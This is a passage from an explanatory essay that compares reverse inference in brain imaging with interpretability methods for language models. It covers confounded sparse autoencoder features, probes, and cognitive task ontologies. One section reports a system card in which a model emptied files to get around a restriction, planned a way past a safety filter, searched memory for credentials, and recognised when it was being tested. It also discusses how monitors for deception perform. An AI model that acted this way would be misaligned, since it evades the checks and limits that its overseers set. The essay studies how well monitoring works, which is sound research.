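The contrast addresses only the first criterion. To test the second, Ma and colleagues found the words on which each candidate was most active and inserted three of them into ordinary web text. They put the words at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. They also tried two- and three-word sequences, and single words with the context that usually comes before them. Scattering "wait" and "let" through a paragraph of web text doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a reasoning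 feature should hardly respond. But between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration became significantly more active.

That range is generous because it counts effects as small as d = 0.2 and classifies each feature by whichever kind of insertion worked best. Counting only large effects (d of at least 0.8), the share is 23% to 66% across the 14 configurations with Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. The test compares web text with and without the inserted words, so a large effect does not by itself mean the feature became as active as it is on real reasoning. Still, in most of these configurations, more than a third of the candidates responded strongly to a few inserted words, and the contrast had not separated these features from the rest.

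For the third criterion, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the remaining candidates per configuration, 248 in all, and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what each feature responded to, wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the guess, and reworded the feature's strongest reasoning examples without changing their meaning. A non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature at more than half its highest level on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false alarms and three misses.

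None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many activated on openers like "Let's break down" or on formal exam phrasing like "We are given". In one of the paper's examples, a feature activates on text that contains no reasoning, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay".

This search shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. A feature that was right on 95% of ordinary text could fail, because an adversarial search needs to find only a few exceptions. The result therefore refutes the claim that any of these features is active when, and only when, a text contains reasoning. But it doesn't measure their Bayes factors, so a feature that fails could still be decent evidence of reasoning.

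Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, which understates the drop on GPQA. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%, and two of the steered models scored lower. Perhaps the steering was strong enough to disrupt the models' answers in general. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning either way, and Ma and colleagues treat it only as a side check.

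### Why sparsity might favour surface cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect results like these. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs across reasoning texts, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies when people or models word and organise the same reasoning differently. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the overall size of the variation. The autoencoder already has one feature for each of the k directions, and it chooses feature values z that minimise

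‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the first term penalises errors in reconstructing h from the features. The second term is λ times the sum of the feature values' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. Because the directions are at right angles, each value can be solved for separately, by shrinking it towards zero by λ/2 or setting it to zero if its size is smaller than that.

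The cue loses only λ/2, however large k is. The variation has a typical size of b/√(k − 1) in each direction, which gets smaller as the number of directions grows. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue keeps 80% of its strength. If the variation covers 4 directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, and about half of its total squared size survives. If it covers 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1 and about 1% survives. The theorem states that the surviving amount is on average at most

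b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and this bound falls exponentially as k grows.

So even an autoencoder with all the right directions available would keep "wait" and discard most of the rest. But the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a network marked "now working step by step" along a single direction, the autoencoder would keep that as easily as it keeps "wait". The argument also assumes a fixed set of features, but training might give common combinations of directions their own features. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and do not claim that it describes how real autoencoders train.

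The study's conclusions cover only single features selected by a contrast. They don't rule out that a group of features jointly tracks reasoning, or that one feature responds both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. Web text is also a crude control because it differs from a mathematical solution in topic, vocabulary and tone, much as a word differs from a fixation cross in more than readability. Comparing worked answers with direct answers to the same questions might yield better candidate features. All three criteria concern the text given to the model, and no part of the study measures whether the model itself is reasoning as it processes 64 tokens of someone else's solution.

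### Misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text that should activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. They never used the feature's label, so a bad label could not lower the feature's score.

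The average feature responded to 92–94% of the new passages in dictionaries of about 65,000 features for the model Gemma 2 2B, and to 85–87% in dictionaries of a million features. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth.

Human judges reviewed 62 passages that had failed to activate their features, to check whether the features seemed to miss them only because the language model had written them badly. The judges didn't know which passages had failed. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

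The true rate of misses may be higher. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped responding when the examples for them were cut short. These exclusions removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones.

Training causes some of the misses. It penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every active feature, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" is active, leaving the broader "maths" feature off reduces the penalty. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. Someone who used the "maths" feature to monitor a model would miss the algebra, and a general "deception" feature could have similar gaps.

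A test that uses new passages in the style of the old ones is also fairly easy to pass. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms", with no language specified. It identified these mentions in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all.

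Some concepts may have no single corresponding feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features from image models with people's descriptions of the pictures. Groups of features matched attributes of birds better than single features did. Purple underparts, which occur in very few of the photographs, had no dedicated feature in one of the autoencoders. Deceptive replies may be similarly rare in the text researchers use to train autoencoders for language models.

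Another approach is to generate artificial data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) contains a synthetic model with 16,384 true features and scores each learned feature on precision (the share of its activations that are correct) and recall (the share of true occurrences it catches). This gives exact rates of false alarms and misses, but only for the synthetic data.

### False alarms when the process is rare

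Suppose researchers have found a far better feature than any of these. It is active in 90% of a model's deceptive replies and in only 1% of its other replies, which gives a Bayes factor of 90. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, one would expect:

| | Deceptive replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 999 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 98,901 |
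| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The feature raises 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are correct. The main weakness in the Broca's area case was low selectivity, with a Bayes factor of about 2. This invented feature is extremely selective and fails only because deception is so rare. For 90% of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

This is easy to overlook when testing a feature. If half the replies in a test set are deceptive, 99% of the same feature's alarms will be correct. Neurosynth's 82% for pain was also based on even odds.

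An alarm that is right 8% of the time is still useful. A reviewer who reads only flagged replies will find a deceptive one in every 12, instead of one in every 1,000. If a second feature were equally selective and its errors were independent of the first one's, both being active would raise the probability of deception to 89%. But if both features respond to the same turn of phrase, they will make the same mistakes, and the second will add very little.

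Researchers can measure all of this much more easily in a network than in a brain. Poldrack had to rely on what published papers reported. A researcher studying a network can record a feature's value on millions of passages, including the zeros, and choose comparison text that resembles the intended use. Showing with 95% confidence that a feature's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest replies with no alarms. Running the network on that many replies takes modest computing, whereas no imaging laboratory could run 30,000 scans for this purpose.

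It is still difficult to decide which replies are deceptive without relying on the feature itself. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and study the result, but a lie told on request may not look the same inside the network as one the model tells without being asked. The base rate of deception in real use is also unknown, and in this example it matters as much as the feature does.

### Probes and the decoder's dictum

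Probes escape some of these problems. A probe's designer starts with labelled examples and can hold some back to count the probe's errors. Probes trained directly on activations are also hard to outperform. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with probes that took sparse autoencoder features as input, and the feature-based probes did better on only 2.2% of datasets.

But researchers may also infer from an accurate probe that the network represents the information the probe decodes. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) discuss the same inference in neuroscience. They call it the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false because a state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries, and a classifier's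 success doesn't show that the system uses it.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where neuroscientists know a good deal about the neural code. Neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns about 2 mm across in humans. A typical fMRI voxel is larger, so it should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can still tell from a scan which way a set of stripes was tilted. They may be using slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image, but nobody is sure which. So even when the brain represents the decoded property, the classifier may be relying on something else.

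Motion provides a second case. Most neurons in the area MT+ are tuned to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in V1, yet classifiers decode direction better from V1. Anyone who judged by decoding alone would wrongly conclude that V1 is the area specialized for motion.

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) apply to AI a warning that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Everything a person can recognise by sight is present in some form in the signals from the eye. A powerful enough classifier could therefore identify objects from the retina alone, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, a powerful probe on an early layer of a network may perform computation that the network itself performs only in later layers.

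They also cite direct evidence that probes pick up unused information. Ravichander and colleagues added a property irrelevant to the network's task at random to half of the inputs in an artificial dataset, and probes still recovered it. Hewitt and Liang showed that an overly flexible probe can even memorise random labels, in which case its accuracy reveals hardly anything about the network. Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, reasoning that later parts of the network could easily read whatever a linear probe can. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. Since most of the processing between a network's layers is non-linear, the network may also use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

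Results from 2025 suggest that linear probes are also vulnerable to confounds. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

As with brain decoding, how much this matters depends on the purpose. A deception monitor only has to predict deception, so it can rely on information the model never uses, as long as that information keeps accompanying deception. That correlation may break when the topic, the language or the model changes. The statement that a model "represents its own reply as false" is a claim about what information the model uses, and a probe's accuracy alone cannot support it.

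### Inferring a model's state from features in practice

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, in which it inferred the model's internal states from features on a large scale. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used automatically generated pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. It then measured these features' activations on transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

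Next, a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters in which a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff reviewed the most worrying clusters by hand. This step directly addresses the failure of feature labels to distinguish reading about deception from deceiving. However, reviewing only flagged transcripts cannot reveal cases that should have been flagged but weren't, and the 1% threshold controls how many transcripts a feature flags, not how many of those flags are correct.

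In one flagged transcript, the model was given a task that required deleting files. A bug had left it without a deletion tool, and it decided to empty the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic took this to mean that the model internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. That may be right, but the feature would also become active if it responded to any account of someone getting around a rule, whether or not the model evaluated its own action.

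Anthropic was more careful about a similar episode, in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script and the model planned a way around it. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, although the plan mentioned neither. Anthropic compared them with the output of an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

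Anthropic also tested some labels by steering. In one transcript, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model stop and refuse, although the label might lead one to expect the opposite. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky act and a negative judgment of it. If so, the feature could be active both when the model is about to do something unsafe and when it is about to refuse, so its activity alone would be weak evidence of which the model will do.

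Anthropic came closest to measuring false alarms when it studied whether the model could tell that it was being tested. It built a probe from pairs of prompts, one describing the situation as a test and the other not, but the probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, so it put more trust in cases that both methods flagged. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company and found signs of such awareness in seven (about 0.3%).

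If the false-alarm rate in the audits is also 0.3%, only about one in 25 of the positive turns there is a false alarm. But Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common when the stakes are high, and the stakes were high in many of the audits but are not in routine coding. At a rate of 3%, about four in ten of the positive turns would be false alarms. Real conversations with stakes as high as those in the audits would be a better control.

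## Do laboratory tasks isolate the mental processes they are named after?

To calculate a Bayes factor for a brain region, researchers have to know when the mental process being studied was engaged. In imaging studies, they nearly always infer this from the name of the task. For example, the 869 language comparisons that Poldrack counted in BrainMap were ones that someone had filed under "language".

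If tasks are labeled with the wrong processes, the map from regions to processes will be wrong too. Suppose a region is active 60% of the time when people use process X and 10% of the time otherwise, which gives a Bayes factor of 6. Suppose also that tasks named after X engage it only 70% of the time, and that other tasks engage it 20% of the time without anyone noticing. A researcher who trusts the names will find the region active in 45% of the "X" tasks and 20% of the others, and will calculate a factor of 2.25 instead of 6. Trusting the names can also make a region look more selective than it is. If all the "X" tasks use written words and the others don't, any region that responds to print will seem selective for X.

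### Adding one step to a task

Pure insertion, the assumption that adding a step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged, goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders. Poldrack and Yarkoni illustrate it with two conditions, one in which people just watch pictures and another in which they press a button whenever a new picture appears. The difference is supposed to be the activity involved in planning and making a movement.

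However, people who have to respond to pictures probably watch them more closely. Let v be the visual activity when people only watch, v′ the visual activity when they also respond, and m the activity for the movement. The subtraction gives

(v′ + m) − v = m + (v′ − v)

The last term is zero only if having to respond does not change visual processing. Otherwise, some of the visual cortex will appear on a map labeled "movement".

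Experimenters can test pure insertion, the assumption that adding a step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged, by running two tasks, each with two ways of responding. If the assumption holds, the difference between the tasks will be the same for both ways of responding. Poldrack and Yarkoni cite one study in which the difference in response times varied with the way of responding, and another in which the difference in brain activity did. They consider pure insertion false in many cases, perhaps most. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, for example, adding a decision about each string changed how the word form area responded to the strings themselves.

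Some experimenters make an existing step harder instead of adding a new one. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a short list and then say whether a test item was on it. Experimenters lengthen the list to increase only the demand on working memory, but a longer list may also discourage people or make them concentrate harder. People also usually take longer in harder conditions, and the fMRI signal roughly adds up over time, so any region that works for longer will look more active, whatever it is doing.

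A contrast can still be useful when pure insertion fails. If v′ − v is small compared with m, the map will be roughly right. Crossing the two factors gives an estimate of the error's size, but experimenters can do this only for factors they thought to vary.

### Two tasks for "response inhibition"

Even if a contrast isolates a single step, researchers still have to show that this step is the process they named the task after. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, call this the operationalization problem. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so researchers infer it from performance on a task. To justify that inference, they would need evidence, independent of the performance, that the capability is involved. They rarely have such evidence, so they rely on a "task model", a set of assumptions about how the stimulus engages the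 capability and how the capability produces the response.

One of their examples is response inhibition, the ability to cancel an action one is about to take. Researchers usually measure it with the stop-signal task, in which people press a key when they see a stimulus such as a face, unless a stop signal follows. The later the signal comes, the more often they fail to stop.

A successful stop produces no response to time, so researchers estimate how long stopping takes. They assume a race between one process that produces the key press and another that cancels it. Suppose someone's median response time is 500 milliseconds, and they fail to stop half the time when the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the face. The cancelling process must then finish about 500 milliseconds after the face, so it takes about 250 milliseconds, which is called the stop-signal reaction time. Researchers take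 a long one to mean poor inhibition, and link it to impulsivity and addiction. The calculation also depends on a form of pure insertion, since it assumes that the stop signal does not change the process that produces the key press.

The Simon task is another supposed measure of response inhibition. People press a left or right button depending on, say, a shape's colour, and ignore its position. They are slower when a shape that calls for the left button appears on the right. According to the usual task model, they automatically start to respond on the side where the shape appeared and have to interrupt that response.

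Francken and colleagues point out that one could also describe the Simon task as a test of decision making and response selection. Figdor's *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* (2011) discusses data in which researchers classified the Simon task under "response selection". So the same scan could count as evidence about inhibition in one analysis and about response selection in another.

Francken and colleagues argue that similar results on the two tasks are reassuring only to someone who has already decided that the tasks measure the same capability. Strict operationalists in the early twentieth century avoided this problem by defining each capability as whatever its task measures. On that view, no two tasks can measure the same capability, and researchers could not use the stop-signal task to infer whether someone can go home after two glasses of wine.

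Researchers can make some progress on whether two tasks share a process without relying on the tasks' names. *Towards a taxonomy of inhibition-related processes* describes experiments in which people did the stop-signal task and another control task at the same time. If both tasks need the same limited process, doing them together should make stopping slower. Stopping slowed when people also had to match shapes, but not when they also did the flanker task, in which they respond to a central item and ignore its neighbours. Researchers commonly use the flanker task to measure response inhibition too, so this result is evidence against a single process behind the stop-signal and flanker tasks. However, the flanker task may have used too little of a shared process to cause interference.

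Brain activity can also provide evidence about whether two tasks involve the same processing. Francken and colleagues cite a study by McDermott and colleagues in which memorising word lists and recalling childhood events, both used to study remembering, activated partly different regions. This suggests that the two tasks involve different processing. But to conclude that two tasks share one mechanism, a researcher must decide which differences between mechanisms matter and where each mechanism ends, and both decisions depend on what the researcher already takes the capability to be.

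### Is the n-back task a working memory task?

In the n-back task, people see a series of letters or digits and respond whenever an item matches the one n places earlier. In the 2-back version, people shown K, R, K should respond at the second K. Poldrack and Yarkoni searched a database of biomedical papers and found 99 abstracts containing the phrase "N-back working memory task". Yet Kane and colleagues had raised serious doubts in 2007 about whether the task validly measures working memory.

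One reason for doubt is that people can do the n-back task in several ways. They might hold the last two letters in mind and update them with each new letter, repeat the letters silently, or respond when a letter feels familiar. Each strategy can produce many correct answers, and a database entry such as "n-back with faces" does not record which strategy people used.

The name "working memory task" also covers tasks with different demands. *How to build a cognitive ontology* contrasts the n-back task, which requires people to keep updating the items they hold in memory, with the forward digit span, in which they only repeat a list of digits in order. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Researchers use this task to measure both working memory and task switching.

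Researchers also disagree about how to define working memory. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions. One stresses keeping a limited amount of information active, and another stresses using information to guide behaviour. The n-back task could measure working memory well under one definition and poorly under another.

### What does the fusiform face area do?

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun named the fusiform face area (FFA), a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to objects. Isabel Gauthier, a leading critic of their interpretation, has replicated that result. The dispute is about what people do when they look at faces but not when they look at objects.

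| View | How faces and objects differ in the contrast | What else should activate the area |
|---|---|---|
| Face module | Only faces engage face perception | Nothing as strongly as faces |
| Individuation | People identify which face it is, but only what kind of object it is | Telling apart similar members of any category |
| Expertise | People have long practice at telling faces apart | Birds in bird experts, cars in car experts |
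| Distributed code | They produce different patterns across a wide area | Other objects, whose weaker responses also carry information |

Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, defend the view that the fusiform face area (FFA) is a module for faces, but they also clearly set out the case that it is for individuation, or telling members of a category apart. People automatically work out whose face they are seeing, whereas they may register a mug only as a mug. Researchers will therefore conclude from the same scans that the FFA is for faces if they describe the two conditions as "seeing a face" and "seeing an object", but that it is for individuation if they describe them as "identifying an individual" and "recognising a category".

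The expertise view is a narrower version of individuation. It applies only when the members of a category share the same parts in the same arrangement and a person has had a lot of practice telling them apart. Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account of its Specialization*, describes training people to recognise individual "Greebles", invented objects with a common layout of parts. After training, upright Greebles activated the FFA more than upside-down Greebles or familiar objects did. Kanwisher suggested this happened because Greebles look like faces.

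The two researchers then designed an experiment together using birds and cars, which look nothing like faces or each other. In all 19 experts they scanned, the FFA responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects. But it also responded more to birds than to cars in bird experts, and the reverse in car experts. The experts' response to birds and cars peaked at the same spot as the preference for faces. Kanwisher chose not to be an author of the paper. A later study by Yaoda Xu, which Kanwisher helped plan, also found a strong effect of expertise in the right FFA.

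Kanwisher still rejects the expertise view. She argues that the effect of expertise is small, may reflect attention, extends beyond the FFA and has failed to replicate in some studies. Gauthier replies that one of those studies trained only six people and another only nine, and that a third tested people's knowledge of modern cars but showed them antique cars in the scanner. When Gauthier's group gave people more demanding tasks that drew attention away from the cars, the effect shrank in most visual areas but remained strong in the middle of the FFA.

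The two sides measure the size of their effects in partly different ways. The usual measure of face selectivity is how much stronger the response to faces is than the response to objects. Gauthier measures the effect of expertise by correlating people's skill at recognising cars with how much more their FFA responds to cars than to other objects. Across five studies, the average correlation was 0.54, so skill accounted for about 29% of the variation between people in that response difference. This is a substantial effect, but faces could still produce a much stronger response than cars even in the best experts.

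Kanwisher and Yovel also rely on evidence from patients with brain damage. Some can no longer recognise faces but can still tell apart members of other categories. Another patient, CK, recognised faces normally but was severely impaired at recognising objects, including the toy soldiers he had collected. If the same mechanism handled faces and all objects a person is expert at recognising, he should have kept his skill with the soldiers. A defender of the expertise view could answer that recognising the soldiers also depended on other visual areas, which were damaged. Gauthier makes a similar point about cars and chess, arguing that the FFA supports only some of the processes that expertise affects.

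Recordings from monkeys have also been interpreted in different ways. In face-selective patches of cortex, 97% of the cells that responded to images responded selectively to faces. Kanwisher and Yovel see this as strong support for a face module. Gauthier argues that if human patches are similar, the face-selective cells must be processing cars in car experts, because the effect of expertise occurs even in the most face-selective spots. If so, faces and objects of expertise should interfere with each other when people process both at once, and she cites several experiments in which they did.

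James Haxby and colleagues proposed in 2001 that this part of the brain represents faces and objects in distributed, overlapping patterns. If so, the FFA's weak responses to non-face objects help represent those objects. Kanwisher and Yovel reply that responses to non-face objects in the monkey face patches were close to zero, so they could not carry much information. They suggest that the weak responses in humans may come from voxels that contain both face-selective and other tissue.

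Researchers also disagree about where the FFA comes from. Gauthier points out that a study of infants four to six months old found no visual area that responded more to faces than to objects. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) reports that young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed areas that responded specifically to those symbols. These results suggest that experience helps create specialised areas. They don't show that the adult FFA is for expertise in general, since an area that forms through experience with faces could still handle only faces.

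The dispute continues, though the evidence for an effect of expertise has become stronger. In *P-curving the fusiform face area*, Burns, Arnold and Bukach (2019) checked whether significant p-values in published studies bunch near zero, as they should if an effect is real, or just below 0.05. They concluded that the FFA does respond to expertise and that selective publication does not explain the results. But some experiments are still hard to interpret. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition in the human visual system* (2013) mentions then-recent experiments suggesting that face-like elements in the objects had activated the FFA, and in 2023 *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result...* still described both views as under discussion.

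The fusiform face area (FFA) probably responds somewhat to objects a person is expert at recognising and much more to faces. Whether that makes it a face area or an expertise area depends partly on whether recognising a friend and identifying a warbler count as the same task.

### Finding the same region in different people

Both sides locate the FFA with a functional localizer, a short scan that compares each person's brain responses to faces and objects. They mark the patch that responds more to faces, then measure its activity in the main experiment. Chauhan and colleagues found the word form area in much the same way. In 2006, Karl Friston and colleagues criticised separate localizer scans, and Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Kanwisher defended them.

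Defenders of localizers point out that functional regions lie in slightly different places in different people. If researchers line up brains by anatomy and average them, they may mix one person's fusiform face area (FFA) with another person's neighbouring tissue. A localizer avoids this and lets laboratories compare results for the same functional region. It also reduces chance findings, because researchers test fewer places.

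Friston and colleagues argued that when researchers run a separate localizer, they have often just split off part of a larger experiment. By varying both factors in one experiment, such as faces against objects and one task against another, researchers could see whether the region's preference for faces changed with the task. They would also be less likely to overlook effects elsewhere in the brain.

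The FFA dispute lends some support to both sides. Gauthier could test the expertise view on the region Kanwisher had named only because the two researchers agreed on how to find it. But Gauthier also notes that the FFA turned out to be two areas in most brains, and an average over the whole region would hide any difference between them. Localizers are a good way to agree on which tissue to study, but the contrast used to find a region doesn't settle its function, even though researchers usually name the region after it.

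### Testing the categories themselves

According to Figdor, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) tested whether brain data could distinguish four supposed components of cognitive control: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They collected patterns of activity from BrainMap for studies of each component and tested whether the patterns could predict the component's label.

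"Response selection" was clearly distinct from the other control processes, whereas "task switching" was hard to tell apart from them. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that response selection is probably a real process, and that labels with no distinct pattern may refer to functions that exist only in the minds of cognitive scientists.

Figdor objects that a label may do badly because researchers use it for a mixed set of tasks. This is plausible for task switching. Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, reports that what people have to do varies widely between experiments and that researchers don't agree on what counts as a switch. Similarly, "response selection" may do well because its tasks use similar stimuli and button presses, which could produce similar activity whether or not the tasks share a mental process. The result can help researchers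 decide which groups of tasks to examine further, but it can't show which processes exist.

Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, used behavioural data alone to test the category of self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. They gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, covering self-regulation and other traits and abilities, and extracted 193 measures. If tasks and questionnaires about self-regulation measure the same thing, people's scores on one should predict their scores on the other, but the study found that they hardly did.

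Noise explains part of this. When 150 people repeated the tests, the average reliability was 0.80 for the questionnaire measures and 0.45 for the task measures. At those levels, even a perfect underlying relationship would show up as a correlation of only about 0.6. However, combining the task measures into a few broader scores made them much more reliable, and those scores still explained on average only 1% of the variation in outcomes such as drinking, smoking, income and mental health, compared with 10% for the questionnaires. The questionnaires had an advantage because people also reported the outcomes themselves, and someone who knows they drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive for that reason.

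The study also casts doubt on the stop-signal task. Eisenberg and colleagues looked for factors, groups of measures on which the same people tend to score high or low. They found five among the tasks, three of which matched parts of a standard model of quick decisions: how fast a person gathers evidence, how much evidence they need before responding, and how long they take to see the stimulus and make the movement. Stop-signal reaction times belonged to the last of these factors, so a long one may partly reflect slow perception or movement rather than poor inhibition. Eisenberg and colleagues note that if they had left out the other timing measures, they would probably have found a separate stop-signal factor and called it response inhibition.

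These results concern differences between people, not the processes that a task engages within a person. Two tasks could both require inhibition but correlate weakly if differences in eyesight, speed or strategy affected the scores more. So the study does not show that the stop-signal task fails to engage inhibition, but it strongly supports Eisenberg and colleagues' conclusion that self-regulation should not be treated as one trait that tasks and questionnaires both measure. Later work has not produced an agreed alternative, and *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation* (2026) still lists the lack of a common definition among the field's main challenges.

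### A catalogue of processes or a catalogue of tasks

Poldrack and others set up the Cognitive Atlas, an online database, to make such disagreements easier to see. It records mental concepts and tasks separately, along with the claimed relations between them. By 2022 it described more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*.

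The Atlas links a concept to a particular contrast within a task rather than to the whole task. In the Sternberg task, for example, comparing lists of similar-sounding and different-sounding items might measure the part of working memory that stores speech sounds. Comparing trials where the test item was on the list with trials where it wasn't might reveal something about how people decide. A label such as "working memory task" doesn't distinguish between these two comparisons.

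Poldrack and Yarkoni hope the Cognitive Atlas will help researchers find out what they disagree about. Two people who argue over whether some process is part of working memory could each list the tasks they have in mind, and might discover that they are just using the term differently. But the Atlas can't determine whether a contrast measures the concept linked to it, because each link only records someone's claim that it does.

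Figdor argues that a useful catalogue of mental processes depends on a systematic catalogue of tasks (a task ontology). If laboratories use the name "Stroop task" for procedures that differ in important ways, pooling their results under one process will mislead. *Apples and oranges* (2025) adds that starting with tasks is practical because researchers can't reasonably disagree about which stimuli or instructions a study used.

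The philosopher Dan Burnston goes further in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, proposing that functions such as memory and attention do not explain behaviour. In his view, they are useful only for suggesting which differences between tasks might affect how the brain processes information. That processing explains what people do, he argues, and there need be no fact about which function was engaged. He also notes that databases such as Neurosynth and the Cognitive Atlas start from the functions researchers believe they are studying, so they offer no specific way to correct the list of functions. He concludes that researchers should put their effort into classifying tasks.

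Under Burnston's proposal, researchers don't have to decide whether the Simon task involves inhibition. They can study what the brain does when the position of a stimulus conflicts with the required response, then check whether the same processing occurs in the stop-signal task. But this makes their findings harder to apply outside the laboratory. People want to know about memory or self-control because those words cover many more situations than a theory of the Simon task does.

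Classifying tasks also requires a standard of similarity. *How to build a cognitive ontology* suggests grouping tasks by several criteria, such as their history, the brain activity they produce and expert judgement, then weighting the criteria to suit the purpose of the research. In its hypothetical example, five working memory tasks fall into three groups by history but two by expert judgement. Choosing the weights could reopen the dispute between Kanwisher and Gauthier. Kanwisher could classify recognising faces and identifying birds as different tasks because the stimuli differ, while Gauthier could group them together because both require an expert to tell similar things apart.

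## Are the capabilities attributed to language models any better defined?

Interpretability researchers, like psychologists, name a capability, choose a task to stand for it and look for the parts that matter to the task. They can at least specify the task exactly, because it consists of text and a scoring rule, but the name of the capability can still be vague. For example, "in-context learning", one of the most studied capabilities of language models, has two common measures, and researchers who used different ones attributed the capability to different attention heads.

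### Two measures of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that people used the term "in-context learning" for two things, both of which a language model does without any change to its weights. One is few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and then does the task on a new case. The other is the general tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues chose to study the second because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and noted that it correlates with few-shot performance on average.

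Their measure is the model's average loss at the 50th token of a text minus its average loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. At 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

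Induction heads formed during the same period. In the GPT-2 circuit for supplying a missing name, they helped detect that a name had occurred before. More generally, they continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then at the next A an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues use the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel as an example, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After induction heads formed, a model got better at completing "the Dursleys", which had already appeared, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" again.

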